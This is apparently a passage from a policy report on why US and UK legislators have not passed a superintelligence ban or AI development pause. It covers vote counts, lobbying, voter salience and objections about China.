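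By December 2025, more than 100 of Britain's roughly 1,450 parliamentarians had signed a statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI. The statement describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto but had still not introduced a bill. The statement does not ask for a pause, and signing it commits a member to much less than a vote does. Leticia García of ControlAI reported after briefing more than 70 parliamentarians that few of them had known much about the risks beforehand. Some legislators may have done nothing about frontier AI mainly because nobody had raised it with them.

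### The Sanders and Casar bill in Congress

The only bill before Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI has not advanced past committee so far. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the Senate bill hadn't moved since September. Sanders gave a speech on 2 December declaring AI a national emergency, although that power belongs to the president, and he plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

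*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. That is enough to hold hearings and schedule votes, but not to pass a pause. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster by the minority, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

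| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 |

Thirty-one members make up about 18% of House Republicans. In the Data for Progress survey, 63% of Republican voters supported the proposal. If Republicans in Congress supported it at the same rate, Congress would easily override a veto.

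Trump would almost certainly veto the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and licensing is part of what Sanders and Casar want. His public remarks are less clear. In September he told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. After the midterms he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But he uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so neither remark shows what he thinks of machines that surpass humans.

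Democrats are divided too. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day, and Casar replied "Yes!" to her. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. But according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, the party's plans cover three other areas: electricity bills near data centres, independent safety assessments of advanced models, and companies' liability for harm. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that reduce the risks without undermining innovation.

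Committees matter as much as party totals. Sanders is due to lead the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can call witnesses, but the bill is under the jurisdiction of the Commerce Committee. Its likely chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, has proposed safety standards written by a federal agency, audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. She could spend the committee's time on her own plan and never take up the bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

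The milder bills also need Republican votes. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't yet agreed to the changes. A stricter bill may appeal more to House Democrats, but it will need votes from at least four Republican senators.

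### Do voters care enough?

Legislators can ignore what a majority wants on an issue if that issue doesn't decide how people vote. In NBC's exit poll, 65% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to MeriTalk. A pause would need votes from Republican legislators, who therefore have less reason to fear their own voters on the subject.

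The Democrats' agenda also fits this explanation. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has named rising electricity costs near data centres as a priority. Voters can see those costs on their bills, and many had just voted on data centres, though they could not vote on the training of frontier models. No member of Congress appears to have lost a seat for refusing to pause that training.

Mismatches between public opinion and law are also common. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared the two on 39 policies in the American states and found that the law agreed with the majority only about half the time, though more often on issues that attracted a lot of attention. By that standard, it would be unusual for a three-month-old proposal with 68% support in one poll to have passed already.

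Salience rose quickly in 2026, though. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes possible presidential candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, hurrying to publish AI plans in September. If low salience were the whole explanation, more attention should bring support for a pause, but so far it has mostly brought proposals for standards.

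### Has the industry blocked a limit?

Sanders blames campaign contributions and lobbying, and in his December speech he urged Congress to stand up to the "hundreds of millions of dollars" spent on them (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). As the bill's sponsor, he isn't a neutral source, and the amount spent doesn't show that the money changed anyone's vote.

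Particular bills provide better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and technology companies lobbied against the original version of New York's RAISE Act before amendments removed its prohibition. In both states, the part that could have kept a model off the market was dropped and the disclosure duties became law, though in California this took a new bill a year later. Companies that had to accept some regulation would have wanted this outcome.

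Companies' lobbying in Washington can differ from their public proposals. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed independent safety tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the proposal but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

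Amodei's proposal could affect the chances of a pause even if he is sincere. He calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his plan gives legislators a way to act on the danger with support from part of the industry. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that such rules would let companies continue developing AI dangerously with official approval.

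The dispute over chip exports suggests that the industry does not always get what it wants. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A year later, the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One provision under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A scandal in November over Nvidia's links to China had helped build support for restrictions, and Congress had not yet passed the bill. Still, the leaders of both parties were prepared to take business away from one of the world's most valuable companies when the argument about China supported a restriction.

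### Do legislators think a pause is a mistake?

The argument about China usually counts against a pause. A legislator who believes that China would continue will expect a national pause to have more downsides and achieve less, and can vote against it without being short-sighted or swayed by money. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, led by two Democrats and a Republican, had more than two dozen members by December. It aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, which is what most people told CBS in September that they wanted.

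Elected officials also object on other grounds. Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 targeted only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A politician under pressure from companies has a motive to find such reasons, so his public statements are weak evidence of what he thinks. But Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests he objected to SB 1047's stricter terms rather than to all regulation of frontier models.

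Two kinds of evidence would help show whether legislators oppose limits because of their own judgement or because of money from AI companies. One is an anonymous survey of legislators that described the same pause twice, once with China taking part and once without. If support rose sharply when China took part, their main objection, which is about China, would probably be sincere. The other is a comparison of how members of Congress who received money from AI companies voted with how similar members who received none voted. This comparison can't be made until Congress votes on a limit.

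The gap between polls and law also depends on the policy. A majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred mandatory standards to a ban, so Congress would be doing roughly what they wanted if it passed standards instead of a pause. But even more of them preferred standards to no regulation, and Congress hasn't passed standards either. Concern about China explains this less well, since both Republicans and Democrats have sponsored the main bills, and none of the bills would stop American companies from training larger models. Trump's opposition to binding rules, the Senate's 60-vote requirement and the companies' lobbying are more likely reasons.
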